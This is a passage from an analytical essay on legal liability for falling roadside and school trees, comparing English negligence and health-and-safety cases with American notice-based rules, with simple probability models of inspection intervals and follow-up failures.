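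He also complains that the courts did not use the National Tree Safety Group's 2011 guidance. Humphries noted on Arbtalk, a forum for people who work with trees, that it was not among the four documents the trial judgment listed as available to landowners. The Forestry Commission published it in December 2011, only weeks before the lime fell and long after the council had chosen its cycle. Stead argues that the courts could still fairly have considered it. Judging an owner by a stricter standard published later would be unfair, because the owner could not have known of it, but this guidance was milder and would have given the judges evidence of how rarely trees kill people.

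The HSE point is the more serious of the two. The HSE recommends a quick visual check for obvious signs of instability, and at Witley a drive-past check would have revealed nothing. If the law required only such a check, Cavanagh's claim might have failed on causation, as the claim in *Micklewright* did. The 2011 guidance would have helped the council less. Bolton (2020) observes in *Tree Risk Management* that this guidance gives no detail on how often to inspect, and its advice, like the HSE's, is to fit inspections to how people use the land. Inspecting every tree on the same cycle is hard to defend under either document.

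The Court of Appeal did not have to decide which guidance was better in general, because it refused the council permission to argue that MacDuff had misapplied Coulson's principles. The appeal concerned only his findings of fact and his view of the expert evidence, which the appeal judges called "unimpeachable". Stead accepts this. MacDuff had preferred one expert's evidence even though that expert had changed position during the case, and a judge who heard different evidence might reach a different result. The decision confirms that MacDuff was entitled to require a two-year inspection interval for this lime, but it does not set that interval for every large tree beside a road.

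### The detection window

A simple calculation illustrates why the difference between inspecting every two years and every three mattered so much at Witley, though neither court reasoned this way.

The detection window is the time between the moment a defect can first be found and the moment it causes harm. Call its length h months, and suppose that inspections come every T months. If a defect is equally likely to appear at any time, the wait until the next inspection is equally likely to be anything from zero to T months. The inspector arrives in time if the wait is no longer than h, which has a chance of h/T. When h is shorter than T, therefore,

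chance of missing the defect = 1 − h/T

and when h is at least as long as T, the chance is zero, because an inspection must fall inside the window.

From the start of September 2009 to the start of January 2012 is 28 months. With a 36-month inspection cycle, the chance of missing the defect is 1 − 28/36, or about 22%. With a 24-month cycle, it is zero. The council was unlucky as well as careless, because a three-year cycle would usually catch such a defect, but this bracket appeared soon after an inspection.

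TEP notes that few diseases can bring a tree to the point of collapse within three years, so the rot had probably begun before the 2009 inspection, perhaps long before, without showing. The inspection interval should depend on how long a defect is visible before the tree collapses, because years of invisible rot give an inspector no extra time to find it.

Real inspectors also miss things. Suppose that each inspection inside the window finds the defect with probability p, independently of the others. If the window is shorter than the interval, the chance of missing the defect becomes 1 − p × h/T. If it is longer, the inspector gets more than one chance. Let n be the whole number of times that T fits into h, and f the fraction left over. At least n inspections fall in the window, and one more does with probability f, so

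chance of missing the defect = (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − f × p)

With a 28-month window, the results are as follows.

| Interval | Inspector finds every visible defect | Finds 80% | Finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0% missed | 3% missed | 21% missed |
| 18 months | 0% | 11% | 36% |
| 24 months | 0% | 17% | 46% |
| 36 months | 22% | 38% | 61% |
| 60 months | 53% | 63% | 77% |

Inspecting more often does not make up for a poor inspector. An inspector who finds half of all visible defects and comes every two years misses about twice as many as a perfect inspector who comes every three. With a perfect inspector, shortening the interval from two years to one gains nothing, at least for a window of this length. TEP similarly notes diminishing returns, in that doubling the number of surveys does not make trees twice as safe.

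The assumption that each inspection is an independent chance to find a defect is optimistic, because an inspector who never looks behind the trunk will miss the same fungal bracket every time. But a bracket grows, so it should be easier to find on a later visit.

The calculation also supports Stead's cheaper suggestion that an expert inspect every three years and somebody with some knowledge of trees take an informal look every year. Suppose the expert misses nothing and the other person notices the bracket half the time. In the 22% of cases where the expert would come too late, that person gets two chances to notice it first, which cuts the 22% to about 6%. At Witley, this could have worked only if the person had got out of the car to look at the tree.

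The 28-month window was known only after the tree had fallen. An owner choosing an inspection interval has to estimate the window from the tree's species, its age and the diseases it may catch. TEP advises that an inspection system should be able to detect the fastest decline that could cause harm. Taken literally, that would require almost constant inspection, so it makes more sense as advice about the few trees where a missed defect would be disastrous.

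### How owners responded

Some landowners feared that the decision would force them to inspect far more trees or fell them as a precaution. The National Tree Safety Group replied that it was not a radical change, and that intervals of three years or more could still be appropriate elsewhere. Barrell expects intervals of three to five years to remain defensible for most trees, provided owners identify the exceptional ones. That may be harder for large landowners than it would have been for Witley, which covers only 11 square kilometres. MacDuff suspected that none of the parish's other trees could do more harm than the lime. Weightmans points out that the appeal judges heard no argument about resources, which would matter more to an authority with thousands of similar trees.

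Hart District Council's *Tree Management Policy 2025* (2025) cites Witley in support of inspecting mature trees beside busy roads every 30 to 36 months, and after gales or heavy snow. It sets an 18-month interval for high-value trees and species prone to wind damage. Hart's policy makes the distinctions that Witley Parish Council's lacked, but a large, healthy lime leaning over a main road could still go three years between routine inspections unless it falls into the 18-month group, and the case offers little support for so long a gap.

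Inspection intervals may also have to change as a tree's condition changes. Ash dieback, a fungal disease, is killing millions of ash trees across the UK, and a declining ash can quickly come close to failing. Barrell says that an ash may need checking every two years once it has lost more than half its leaves, even if a longer interval was reasonable while it was healthy.

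## Inspections that missed or lost a warning: the A45 tree and the Newcastle school tree

Witley Parish Council lost because it left too long between inspections. Highways England, the government-owned company that ran England's main roads, also lost, although its inspection was more recent. A contractor had surveyed its trees on the A45 ten months before one fell.

At about six in the evening on 18 December 2013, a 17-metre lime tree fell from the central reservation of an unlit dual carriageway into the path of Paul Singh, who was driving towards Rugby. His car hit it at about 50 miles an hour, and his 19-year-old son, Ryandeep Colar, was very seriously injured. The fungus *Kretzschmaria deusta* had rotted the tree. It usually starts in the roots and the centre of the base, so the outer wood can keep the crown alive until the decay is advanced. Its fruiting bodies are also small and easy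 to miss.

Mithani (2019), the county court judge in *Colar and Singh v Highways England Company Ltd*, held the company liable. County court decisions do not bind other courts, and the company's barrister said it would appeal. But the judgment describes in unusual detail how an inspection can go wrong.

### An inspection by car

Highways England had hired a contractor, Amey, to look after this part of the road. Every 28 days, two of Amey's staff drove along it slowly while one of them watched the road and its surroundings and recorded any problems. They had last done so the day before the accident. Amey also used arboriculturists to survey the trees, and one surveyed this stretch on 19 February 2013. Her list of trees that needed work did not include the lime. The company argued that this meant a qualified person had looked at the lime and found nothing seriously wrong.

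The company did not call the surveyor as a witness. In a June 2019 email, she described "driven surveys", in which someone drove an arboriculturist around the network to spot visible problems, and said she had not inspected each tree. A regional director of the company inferred from the survey's map coordinates that she must have walked. The director had taken up that post more than three years after the survey, and Mithani considered the inference speculation. He found that the surveyor had stayed in the car, from which she could have seen little beyond the obvious. Even the company's expert, Julian Forbes-Laird, said that when he was a highway tree inspector he drove at no more than 15 miles an hour and then got out to look at particular trees.

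Mithani thought the monthly drives would at most have picked up the odd fallen branch. The company also contradicted itself by saying both that the surveyor must have walked, because a drive alone would not have been adequate, and that the monthly drives would have revealed a bad tree.

It also claimed that Amey had made an extra inspection in 2012. It could not say who made it or on what date, had no record of the findings, and withheld Amey's email about the inspection as a matter between itself and its contractor. Mithani found that this inspection never happened.

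He also rejected the company's three-year cycle. He thought that large, old trees beside fast traffic on a dark road needed inspecting at least every 18 months, and preferably every 12, without a risk assessment to justify a longer interval. But Singh and Colar could not win on this point, because Amey had surveyed the road within the previous year. They had to show that the survey itself was inadequate.

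### What using a contractor changed

Highways England was entitled to leave inspections to a qualified contractor, but it had to check that the contractor was doing them properly. Mithani found it had handed over the whole job without monitoring any of it. The director said Amey had written a document in 2009 on how it would do the work, but the company never produced it. Nobody could show what instructions the surveyor had received or what she was supposed to look for. The general guidance the company relied on described what inspections should achieve but not how to do them.

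The Staines case established that an owner who wants a safety inspection must ask for one. *Colar* adds that a highway authority must also check whether it is getting one. Mithani did not say how much monitoring would have been enough. Reading Amey's method and asking for a sample of its records would have taken little effort, and would probably have shown that the inspectors were not getting out of the car.

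The missing documents also affected the trial. Singh and Colar had argued that the tree was part of the highway, which would have imposed a stricter duty under the Highways Act 1980. The company would then have had to prove that it took reasonable care, and the claimants would not have had to prove that better care would have prevented the accident. Mithani decided that a tree among hundreds in a central reservation was not part of the road, so the claimants still had to prove carelessness.

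Mithani also held Amey's missing evidence against it. When a party fails without good reason to call a witness who could be expected to help, an English court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case, provided the other side has some evidence on the point. Mithani drew this inference about the surveyor, Amey's other staff and Amey's documents, but said he would have reached the same findings without it.

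### Whether a better inspection would have found the disease

The claim in *Micklewright v Surrey County Council* had failed because a proper routine check would not have led to a closer one, and the claimants here still faced the same problem. Forbes-Laird said that thick shoots hid the base of the lime and the fungus would not yet have produced fruiting bodies in February. On his account, an inspector who cleared away the shoots would probably still have found nothing.

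The claimants' expert, Roderick Benzies, then found photographs on Bing that showed a tree that looked unwell. They were dated 14 March 2013, about a month after the survey. Both experts had already given evidence, but the judge admitted the photographs and recalled the experts to discuss them. Forbes-Laird thought the most likely explanation was that somebody had pruned the tree in 2012. He also suggested road salt or drought.

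No document mentioned any pruning, and Mithani had already found that the 2012 visit did not take place. He dismissed salt and drought as speculation, which left disease as the remaining explanation. The lack of records damaged the company's case because it could neither prove the earlier inspection nor use it to explain why the tree looked ill.

Forbes-Laird accepted that if nobody had pruned the tree, he might well have called for further investigation, and that digging at its base would probably have revealed the disease. He had earlier estimated that decay could have been found by digging at least six months before the fall, and perhaps as much as two years before. The time available to find decay therefore depends on the inspection method as well as the disease, since an inspector who digs may have many more months to find it than one who only looks at the bark.

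The surveyor only had to notice that something was wrong and arrange a closer examination, not identify the fungus. Mithani found that the tree's appearance should have prompted her to do so. He would have reached the same conclusion from older photographs from 2009, which showed a thin crown and large dead branches.

He also said that even if nobody could have seen signs of the disease before the tree fell, leaving the public exposed would have been "an unacceptable risk". This remark is more doubtful, because taken literally it would make owners liable for rot that no routine inspection could reveal, which *Noble v Harrison* and *Micklewright* do not support. It was also unnecessary, because he had found that the signs were visible.

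The shoots around the trunk raise the same difficulty as the ivy at Staines. Forbes-Laird said he would probably have asked for their removal, but that highway authorities rarely did this and it was not "the industry norm". Mithani held that a tree in a position of "extreme high risk" called for best practice, whatever the norm was. A professional inspecting a tree beside a busy road may therefore have to uncover the trunk, even if a householder would not have to.

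### Judging inspectors by their competent colleagues

The usual test for a professional's judgement comes from a medical case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A person who claims a special skill must work with the skill of an ordinary competent practitioner. They are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of practitioners accepts as proper, even if other practitioners would have acted differently. So an injured person must show that no competent inspector would have passed the tree, and it is not enough to find an expert who would have called for further tests.

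The parties in *Bowen (A Child) & Ors v The National Trust* agreed that this test applied to tree inspectors. In June 2007, a school group sheltered from the rain under an old beech at Felbrigg Hall, a National Trust estate. A branch nearly 22 metres long, weighing 1.5 to 2 tons, broke off without warning. It killed one child and seriously injured three others.

Two trained inspectors had examined the beech in January that year, and again three weeks later after gales. The judge, Mackay J, found that they must have seen bulges where the branch joined the trunk. The bulges were extra wood, which trees grow in response to stress. The claimants' expert thought they showed an obvious defect, but the Trust's expert said they were common on old beeches and did not make a failure likely. A crack had formed on top of the branch, where nobody on the ground could see it.

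Mackay J asked whether "no reasonable tree inspector" could have decided to leave the tree alone, and found that a reasonable inspector could have. The inspectors had considered where the tree stood as well as its condition. About 14 people a day walked under the branch, and the estate's forester accepted that he would have marked the tree for attention in a busier place. Their judgement proved disastrously wrong, but Mackay J said that events can always prove a risk assessment wrong.

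The claim in *Hoyle v Hampshire County Council* (2022) failed for similar reasons. *Insight 217* (2022), by the law firm Horwich Farrelly, describes how a roadside cherry tree fell on David Hoyle's car in June 2017 and killed him. Inspectors had looked at the tree in February and November 2016, according to Local Government Lawyer's *County council defends High Court claim brought after driver killed*. Both sides accepted that the inspectors were qualified and the council's inspection timetable was adequate. The family relied on Jeremy Barrell, the consultant who later criticised the vocabulary used at Witley. He said that the crown was badly unbalanced towards the road, that the tree had no significant structural roots on the side next to a ditch, and that any competent inspector should have noticed these defects.

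The judge, Kirsty Brimelow, was not persuaded that the tree had a defect. A council arborist who went to the scene said that wind had heaved it out of very wet ground. The family had also not shown that every competent inspector would have spotted a defect if there was one. The family also failed to prove causation. Brimelow found that a higher risk score from the inspector would not have led the council to start work before the accident, and the family could not show that the work would have kept the tree standing.

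In *Parker v National Trust* (2021), the claim over the horse chestnut at Lyme Park, the experts agreed that it was reasonable to walk past each tree every three years and look for obvious defects. According to Local Government Lawyer, the only remaining dispute was over the quality of one inspection in December 2014. The Trust won on that point. LexisNexis' *England and Wales* (2021) cites the case in support of basing inspections on the probability that a tree will injure someone.

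The time since the last inspection does not explain these results. The National Trust won *Parker* with an inspection that was 20 months old, while Highways England lost with one that was half as old.

*Colar* is harder to reconcile with the Bolam test. Mithani thought the test had little relevance and said that if the survey followed the industry norm, the norm was inadequate. *Bowen* partly reconciles the two, because Mackay J applied the Bolam test to the inspectors' judgement but ordinary negligence principles to the Trust's systems and training. Most of the failures on the A45 were in the system, and a surveyor who never gets a proper view of a tree has not made a professional judgement about it.

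The decision not to clear the shoots looks more like a judgement the Bolam test protects. But a habit can be common even if no responsible body of inspectors considers it proper, and courts can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. Forbes-Laird could not point to a published version of the norm. He said he had spent eight years trying to persuade the British Standards Institution to commission a standard for tree safety inspection.

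Forbes-Laird had also been the claimants' expert in *Bowen*, where Mackay J found him inclined to set unrealistic standards. He told Mithani that past judicial criticism had made him wary of setting standards too high. Mithani found that Forbes-Laird was supporting Highways England's case instead of giving impartial evidence. Without a written standard, a court's view of normal practice can depend heavily on which expert the judge believes.

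### The willow at Gosforth Park First School

On the A45, the surveyor never raised a warning. In Newcastle, an inspector did, and the council lost track of it.

Newcastle City Council looked after the trees at Gosforth Park First School under a contract that covered regular inspections and survey reports, according to *Newcastle City Council fined for failings in tree fatality* (2023) by BALI, a landscaping trade association. In February 2018, a council inspector found decay in a willow, on the side under tension, and recommended further investigation. The tree was found at that inspection to need another detailed look within six months, according to *Newcastle City Council fined over 6 year old's death from falling tree* (Kumar, 2023).

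That examination never took place. The council was moving to a new computer system for managing its trees. Forbes Solicitors (2023) say the recommendation stayed on the old system, while staff recorded five later inspections at the school on the new one. The council also sent the report to the wrong place, so the school did not know about the concern.

District Judge Zoe Passfield, who sentenced the council, said that the later inspections appeared to be the "bare minimum" and wrongly rated the willow as in "fair condition". One lasted only a minute, according to IBTimes UK's *Six-year-old girl dead, crushed by rotting tree*. Earlier in 2020, the council postponed a planned review of its tree team because of the Covid pandemic. The council's barrister told the court that this review could have revealed the willow's condition.

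In April 2020, somebody made a new entry in the computer system, and the judge said this effectively wiped the 2018 note. That is hard to reconcile with Forbes Solicitors' account, in which the note never left the old system. The note may have been lost in stages, but in both accounts the staff who inspected the tree in June 2020 did not act on the warning.

The willow fell in strong winds on 25 September 2020, while children were playing underneath it at lunchtime. Most climbed out. Ella Henderson, six, was trapped under a section too heavy for the staff to lift, and she died in hospital the next morning. An examination after the tree's removal found extensive fungal fruiting bodies. The prosecution said someone with a basic tree inspection qualification should have noticed them.

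The council's staff inspected the school's trees six times in 28 months, far more often than the court required at Witley. If each of the five later visits had a 50% chance of catching the decay, independent of the others, the chance of all five missing it would have been about 3%. The visits were probably not independent, especially if the later inspectors could not see the 2018 note.

### A criminal conviction

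The HSE prosecuted the council under section 3(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Carey reports that the section requires employers to run their undertakings so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to risks to health or safety. The council pleaded guilty in January 2023, and the judge reduced the fine from £420,000 to £280,000 because of the plea. No civil court decided whether the council was negligent.

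Unlike negligence, this offence consists of exposing people to a risk, so the prosecution does not have to prove that the breach injured anyone. The council could have been guilty even if the willow had fallen on an empty playground at night. Once the prosecution has shown that people were exposed to a risk, section 40 of the Act requires the defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, whereas in a negligence claim the injured person normally has to prove carelessness.

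The criminal duty also sets a different balance between cost and risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the test can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than Hand's formula would justify. On paper, this makes the criminal duty stricter than negligence, which seems inconsistent with the suggestion in *Witley* that guidance on avoiding prosecution may set a lower standard than negligence. One possible explanation is that such guidance describes what the regulator will enforce, which may be less than the Act allows it to.

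A fine does not compensate the family. Section 47 of the Act prevents people from suing for a breach of section 3, so a compensation claim needs another legal basis, usually negligence. Because the council pleaded guilty, no court tested its legal arguments, and the case is therefore weak authority on what negligence law requires.

A civil claim would probably have been strong on these facts. The inspector's warning gave the council actual notice of a possible danger, and a court would be unlikely to accept that the council stopped knowing about it when its staff lost the note. Causation also looks easier to prove than in *Micklewright*. Derby City Council's *Health and Safety* (2023), a notice to schools, quotes the HSE as saying that a closer examination would have revealed the extent of the decay and "no doubt the tree would have been felled".

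Other councils have been convicted after deaths from falling branches. Staffordshire County Council paid a £300,000 fine over the death of Neville Scattergood, who was hit by an oak bough on a footpath in 2019. The council's *Council fined over accidental death* (2021) says the oak had not been subject to "proactive maintenance". HSE's *Fine for council after man ‘who loved life’ killed by falling tree* describes a case against Cheshire East Council in which a limb had fallen from the same tree less than a year before the fatal accident. An HSE inspector said the council had learned nothing from it. The council paid a substantial fine, while a company, Ansa Environmental Services, also pleaded guilty to breaching section 3(1) but paid a nominal £5 because the judge thought it disproportionate to fine both.

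### Recording, assigning and completing the follow-up

The council at Newcastle failed at three steps in following up the warning: recording it where later inspectors would see it, giving the work to a particular person, and making sure that person finished it. No court has divided the duty to follow up a warning into separate steps, but the facts of this case suggest these three.

The steps multiply. Let p be the chance that an inspector notices a defect, r the chance that the record survives, a the chance that it reaches the right person, and c the chance that this person acts in time. If these are independent,

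chance that a defect leads to action = p × r × a × c

If p is 80% and each of the other three probabilities is 90%, the result is about 58%. A perfect inspector would raise it to 73%, while perfect follow-up would raise it to 80%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an organisation that keeps improving its inspectors while losing their reports may be spending money on the wrong problem.

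Courts have not required owners to record every healthy tree. The National Trust's inspectors in *Bowen* recorded only trees that concerned them, and the experts did not criticise this for medium-risk areas. The Trust won partly because its forester testified about how he normally inspected a beech. Amey's surveyor also listed only the trees that needed work, but nobody who knew how she had worked gave evidence. The lime's absence from her list could have meant she had examined it and found it sound, or that she had never looked at it properly. A short note of which trees an inspector examined, and how, would settle that question years later.

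Assigning the work includes warning whoever controls the place where people are at risk. Forbes Solicitors advise schools to fence off the area around a suspect tree until the responsible body has dealt with it. Gosforth Park could have done this cheaply within a day if the council had sent the report to the right school.

The follow-up does not always have to be immediate. In *Noble*, Rowlatt J allowed a reasonable time to fix a known danger, and in *Hoyle* the judge did not criticise the council for work it would not have started before the accident. But Newcastle's inspector had asked for another look within six months, and the willow fell about two years after that deadline. A warning with a deadline should stay open until somebody has done the work or explained why not. Recording a tree as "fair" after a quick visit should not cancel a request for a detailed examination, because an inspector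 cannot resolve the concern behind the request that way.

After Ella's death, Newcastle restructured its tree team, improved its training and gave every tree on council land a safety category. In 2021 the council also announced inspections based on detailed computer models of its trees (Newcastle City Council, 2021). Its new policy requires a yearly review of its tree management, and its report covers both completed work and inspections (Newcastle City Council, 2026). Annual totals alone would not have prevented the willow's failure, because they can look good even when one urgent job has been missed. Someone would also have to compare each recommendation with the work done on that tree.

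## No duty to search for invisible decay: Ivancic v Olmstead and Taylor v Olsen

English courts expect the owner of a roadside tree to inspect it, and they differ over how closely and how often. Many American courts instead ask first what the owner knew or could easily have seen. If the tree showed no outward sign of decay, the owner usually wins, even if nobody had looked at it for years.

On 26 September 1980, Daniel Ivancic was working on his truck in his parents' driveway in Fultonville, New York, when a limb from the neighbour's maple fell in a heavy windstorm and seriously injured him. The neighbour, Mary Olmstead, had owned her land since 1970 and testified that she had not inspected the tree for over ten years. A jury awarded Ivancic $3,500. The trial judge thought the jurors had struck a compromise and ordered a new trial, but an appeal court dismissed the claim, and the New York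 Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the dismissal.

In *Ivancic v. Olmstead*, Jasen (1985) wrote for a unanimous court that an owner is liable for a falling tree only if they had actual or constructive notice of its defect. Ivancic did not claim that Olmstead knew of any decay. On constructive notice, Jasen held that neighbouring landowners have "no duty to consistently and constantly check all trees for nonvisible decay". Decay must be "readily observable" before an owner has to act on it.

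Ivancic's expert first saw the tree on the morning of the trial, when only an eight-foot stump remained. From the stump and some photographs, he surmised that water had entered through a hole left by a lost limb and rotted the wood. But the hole was about eight feet up, in the fork of the tree, where an ordinary inspection would probably have missed it. No witness who had seen the maple standing remembered any sign of decay, even a dead leaf.

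Jasen called the ten years without an inspection irrelevant because Olmstead would have found nothing if she had looked. The claim in *Micklewright v Surrey County Council* failed for much the same reason, but there the trial judge first held that the council's inspections were inadequate. Jasen never decided whether ten years was too long, so *Ivancic* gives owners little guidance on how often to inspect.

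The rule does not excuse a failure to notice visible decay. Jasen distinguished an earlier case, *Harris v Village of East Hills*, in which a village was liable for a tree with a cavity that ordinary inspection would have revealed. The county was expected to inspect the trees from the highway, and it was not liable because the cavity faced away from the road. Whether decay is readily observable therefore depends partly on where the law expects the defendant to inspect from.

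Liability also depends on what an ordinary person would understand. In *Sleezer v Zap*, McCarthy (2011) applied the New York rule to two limbs that fell on a passing driver. The driver's arborist found no rot, but thought that the larger limb's length, angle and weight would eventually cause an accident. The claim failed because the arborist did not say that a non-expert would have recognised the danger. Similarly, Coulson did not expect Kathleen Hind to know about the weak fork in her ash tree.

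### How far an inspection must go

In Oregon, a driver named Taylor hit a tree that had just fallen across a county road on a dark, windy January evening. The tree was about 85 feet tall and had stood on the county's land beside the road, next to land that Marion Olsen had bought in 1973 for logging. In the five or six weeks before the accident, Olsen had logged about half his timber, including the trees next to this one.

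Olsen argued that he had no duty of care for the tree. Earlier courts had often accepted this argument from rural owners. In a 1921 Minnesota case, the judges worried that a sympathetic jury might award damages worth a farmer's whole farm. Linde (1978), in *Taylor v. Olsen*, thought that growing traffic and suburbs had weakened that view, and refused to decide an owner's duty by whether the land was labelled "urban" or "rural". The duty depended on actual conditions, such as how busy the road was and what the owner was doing with the trees. About 790 vehicles a day used this road, so one would reach a fallen tree within about two minutes on average. Olsen was also a logger who had been working right beside the tree. A jury could have found that he should have inspected it, provided there was evidence that an inspection would have revealed the danger.

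Taylor had no such evidence. The rot was in the centre of the trunk, and probably could have been found only by chopping or boring into the wood. Linde said that Taylor needed some evidence either that Olsen should have suspected decay in this tree, or that cutting into the trunk was "a common and ordinary method of examining trees generally". Only Olsen testified about cutting. He said that finding hidden rot meant drilling or chopping, but nobody testified that people normally did this to standing trees. Neighbours had noticed the tree swaying violently in strong winds after the logging, but Linde did not think this was enough to require Olsen to cut into the trunk, especially as the tree belonged to the county.

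Taylor's first option resembles the trigger in staged inspection. The second goes further than anything in Hind's case, because it would let a jury consider whether an owner should have drilled into a tree with no warning signs, if enough people inspected trees that way.

### How the states differ

Iowa followed New York in *Meyers v. Delaney*. Richard Meyers's foot was badly cut in 1990 when a limb fell from his neighbours' catalpa tree. He and his wife argued that the neighbours should have inspected the tree regularly for hidden decay, a duty that Neuman (1995) thought would be "onerous indeed". The limb was green and leafy, and the rot was sixteen feet above the ground. A friend of the owners had been up in the tree a year earlier to remove a dead limb and noticed nothing that worried him. He was not a professional, but he had trimmed or felled about fifty trees for firewood. Even the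 Meyerses' expert accepted at trial that nothing about the tree would have alerted the owners.

Georgia expects urban owners to take reasonable care in inspecting their trees, but limits the duty to "patent visible decay", according to *Timber*, an article on the state's law.

Ohio uses the urban-rural distinction that Linde rejected. In *Heckert v. Patrick*, Holmes (1984) held that rural owners do not have to inspect their roadside trees, but must act if they have actual or constructive notice of an obvious defect. Urban owners must take reasonable care, including inspection. Holmes reasoned that checking a few trees in a town is a light burden, while checking a forest could be an immense one.

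The case concerned a limb that fell in front of a motorcycle on a country road, and the landowner won. A horticulturist said in a written statement that the tree had been dying for years, but Holmes thought the horticulturist had seen only its interior after the limb fell. Three of the seven judges disagreed, pointing out that the horticulturist had called the deterioration "visible and apparent" and had mentioned other limbs that had already fallen.

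In October 2018, an ash tree fell from land owned by a landfill company, Rumpke, onto Carl Tauchert's vehicle near Cincinnati. He died of his injuries some months later. The trial court decided that the area was rural and that Rumpke had no notice of any defect, and it granted the company summary judgment. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, available only when the important facts are not in real dispute. Zayas (2024), in *Tauchert v. Rumpke Sanitary Landfill, Inc*, reversed that ruling and sent the case back for trial. The appeals court did not decide whether the road was urban or rural, because important facts were in dispute either way.

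If it was rural, the jury would have to decide whether the defect was obvious. The family's expert said the ash had been dead for several years, had no leaves or small branches, and that any layperson could have seen the danger. Rumpke's expert relied on photographs showing intact bark and argued that the family's expert had examined the wrong stump.

If the land was urban, the jury would have to decide whether Rumpke had been careful enough. Two managers called a tree service when they noticed trees that looked wrong as they drove around, but neither was qualified to assess trees. Both experts thought a yearly check by a tree service would have been reasonable. Rumpke's expert believed the company had arranged such checks, but the managers' evidence contradicted this.

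Judge Bergeron agreed with Zayas on the result but wanted Ohio to abandon the distinction. The road looked like deep forest, yet a major highway, shopping centres and tens of thousands of homes were a few minutes' drive away, and Bergeron could not say how wide an area a jury should consider. Judge Winkler, dissenting, thought the road was plainly rural. Nobody found Tauchert for about half an hour after the tree fell. Winkler also objected that a defect an arborist could discover was not necessarily apparent to a layperson driving past.

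An appeal court in Pennsylvania has gone much further. In June 2019, a 110-year-old oak came down a steep hillside in Aliquippa onto James Harris's car and broke his neck. Danielle Felouzis, who owned the hillside, had never inspected the trees or hired anyone to do so, although she had long seen fallen trunks and branches there. Her arborist said the oak would have looked healthy. The jury found her negligent, and Kunselman (2025), in *James Harris, Jr. v. Danielle M. Felouzis*, upheld the verdict even though Harris had not proved any defect in the tree. Jurors could decide that leaving a tall, old tree on a steep slope above a busy highway was dangerous in itself.

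Bender (2025), dissenting in the same case, replied that healthy trees sometimes fall and nobody is to blame. A duty to inspect makes sense only if an inspection could find something to fix, and Bender asked what the owner of a healthy tree must do. The only safe answer might be to cut it down. The objection is serious because the verdict does not establish which healthy trees other owners may keep. But the trunks already lying on the slope were a warning to Felouzis, so the case need not mean that an owner is liable for every old tree.

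The council had to inspect the lime at Witley more often because of its size, age and position, but Cavanagh still had to show that an inspection would have revealed the decay. In Pennsylvania, similar features were enough for liability even if the tree had no decay.

### Natural and artificial conditions

Under the old common law, American courts did not require landowners to remove a natural hazard, however much harm it threatened and however easy it was to remove, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Sprecher v. Adamson* (1981). But they applied ordinary negligence rules to artificial hazards, such as a sign hanging over a pavement.

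The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, kept this distinction but gradually narrowed the immunity. It binds a court only if the court adopts it. The first version, in 1934, took no position on roadside trees. The second, in 1965, required reasonable care from urban owners with trees near a highway and left the rural question open. The third, in 2012, dropped the urban test and looked at how people use the land. Leone (2016), in *Edward J. Scannavino v. Marie Walsh and Everett Walsh*, sets out its terms:

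- For artificial conditions, the possessor of the land must take reasonable care.
- For natural conditions on commercial land, the possessor must also take reasonable care.
- For natural conditions on other land, the possessor must take care only if they know of the risk or it is obvious.

A comment adds that the rule for non-commercial land imposes no duty "to inspect for latent danger". In its example, a homeowner is not liable when a native tree on the property, which has an internal disease, drops a piece on a parked car in a storm. Rumpke might be worse off under this version than under Ohio's rural rule, because a landfill company's land is probably commercial even if it is wooded.

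A tree can also count as artificial if someone planted it. Appelwick (2009), in *Rosengren v. City of Seattle*, considered three birches that a couple had planted about three feet from a pavement. A pedestrian broke her wrist after tripping on a slab that the court assumed the roots had lifted by about an inch. Appelwick held that because the couple had planted the trees, they had to take reasonable care that the trunks, branches and roots did not endanger people on the pavement. In Leone's case, wild trees had allegedly damaged a neighbour's retaining wall, and the owners were not liable because they had neither planted nor preserved the trees.

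One reason to expect more of people who create a hazard is fairness. Leone quotes an earlier New Jersey judgment in which the court considered it unfair to hold owners liable for natural hazards "just because" they happen to live there. Another reason is that the creator can often prevent the harm more cheaply. Seattle's arborist said that planting the birches a little further away would have avoided the damage. The couple could have done that at no extra cost when they planted the trees, whereas someone who inherits a mature tree can only watch it, treat it or fell it.

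People can also create a danger by removing trees. Appelwick describes *Albin v National Bank of Commerce*, a Washington case in which loggers had cleared the timber around a tree that later fell on a motorist. The owner had no duty to inspect a natural forest, but could be liable for a danger the logging created if the owner knew or should have known of it. The jury found for the owner. Taylor had made a similar claim, that Olsen's logging had removed the tree's windbreak, but the trial court struck it at her request.

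The line between natural and artificial conditions can be hard to draw decades later, when nobody remembers whether a tree was planted. The second Restatement also counts changes made by previous owners, so a buyer can inherit an artificial condition. Even when a tree is an artificial condition, its owner owes only reasonable care, which may not include searching for hidden rot.

### Cost, and the owner who never looks

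If a maple like Olmstead's fell on a passing car in England and its owner had not looked at it for ten years, the owner would probably be in breach of duty, because Coulson required regular informal checks. But the driver would still lose, as in New York, if the only sign of decay was a hole that nobody could see from the ground.

Now suppose that a large fungal bracket had grown low on the far side of the trunk, and that an ordinary owner walking around the tree would have recognised it as a bad sign. An English owner would probably lose. So would a New York owner, since an ordinary inspection would have revealed the bracket. An owner in rural Ohio would have a much better defence, because they had no duty to walk around the tree. English and American courts mostly agree about decay that nobody could have seen, but disagree more about signs that an owner would have found only by going to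 look.

The best argument for requiring notice is the cost of inspecting large numbers of trees. Rumpke's expert counted about 48,000 trees on 320 wooded acres. At an assumed $100 per tree, having an expert inspect each one once would cost $4.8 million. Holmes quotes Prosser and Keeton's leading textbook, which says that inspecting and improving rural land could cost more than the land is worth.

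This argument is weaker for trees beside a road. Rumpke's woodland has about 150 trees an acre. If they are evenly spread, a strip 100 feet deep along a mile of road contains about 1,800, and most of the other 46,000 could never reach a car. Looking over 1,800 trees from the roadside might take a day or two. The burden of inspection therefore justifies not searching every tree for hidden rot, but does much less to justify never looking at those beside the road.

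The main objection to the notice rule is that it can reward an owner who never looks. An owner who finds a crack has actual notice and must pay to deal with it, while one who does not look avoids that expense and can argue after an accident that the crack was not obvious. Constructive notice is supposed to prevent this, but it cannot where the law does not require owners to look, as in rural Ohio.

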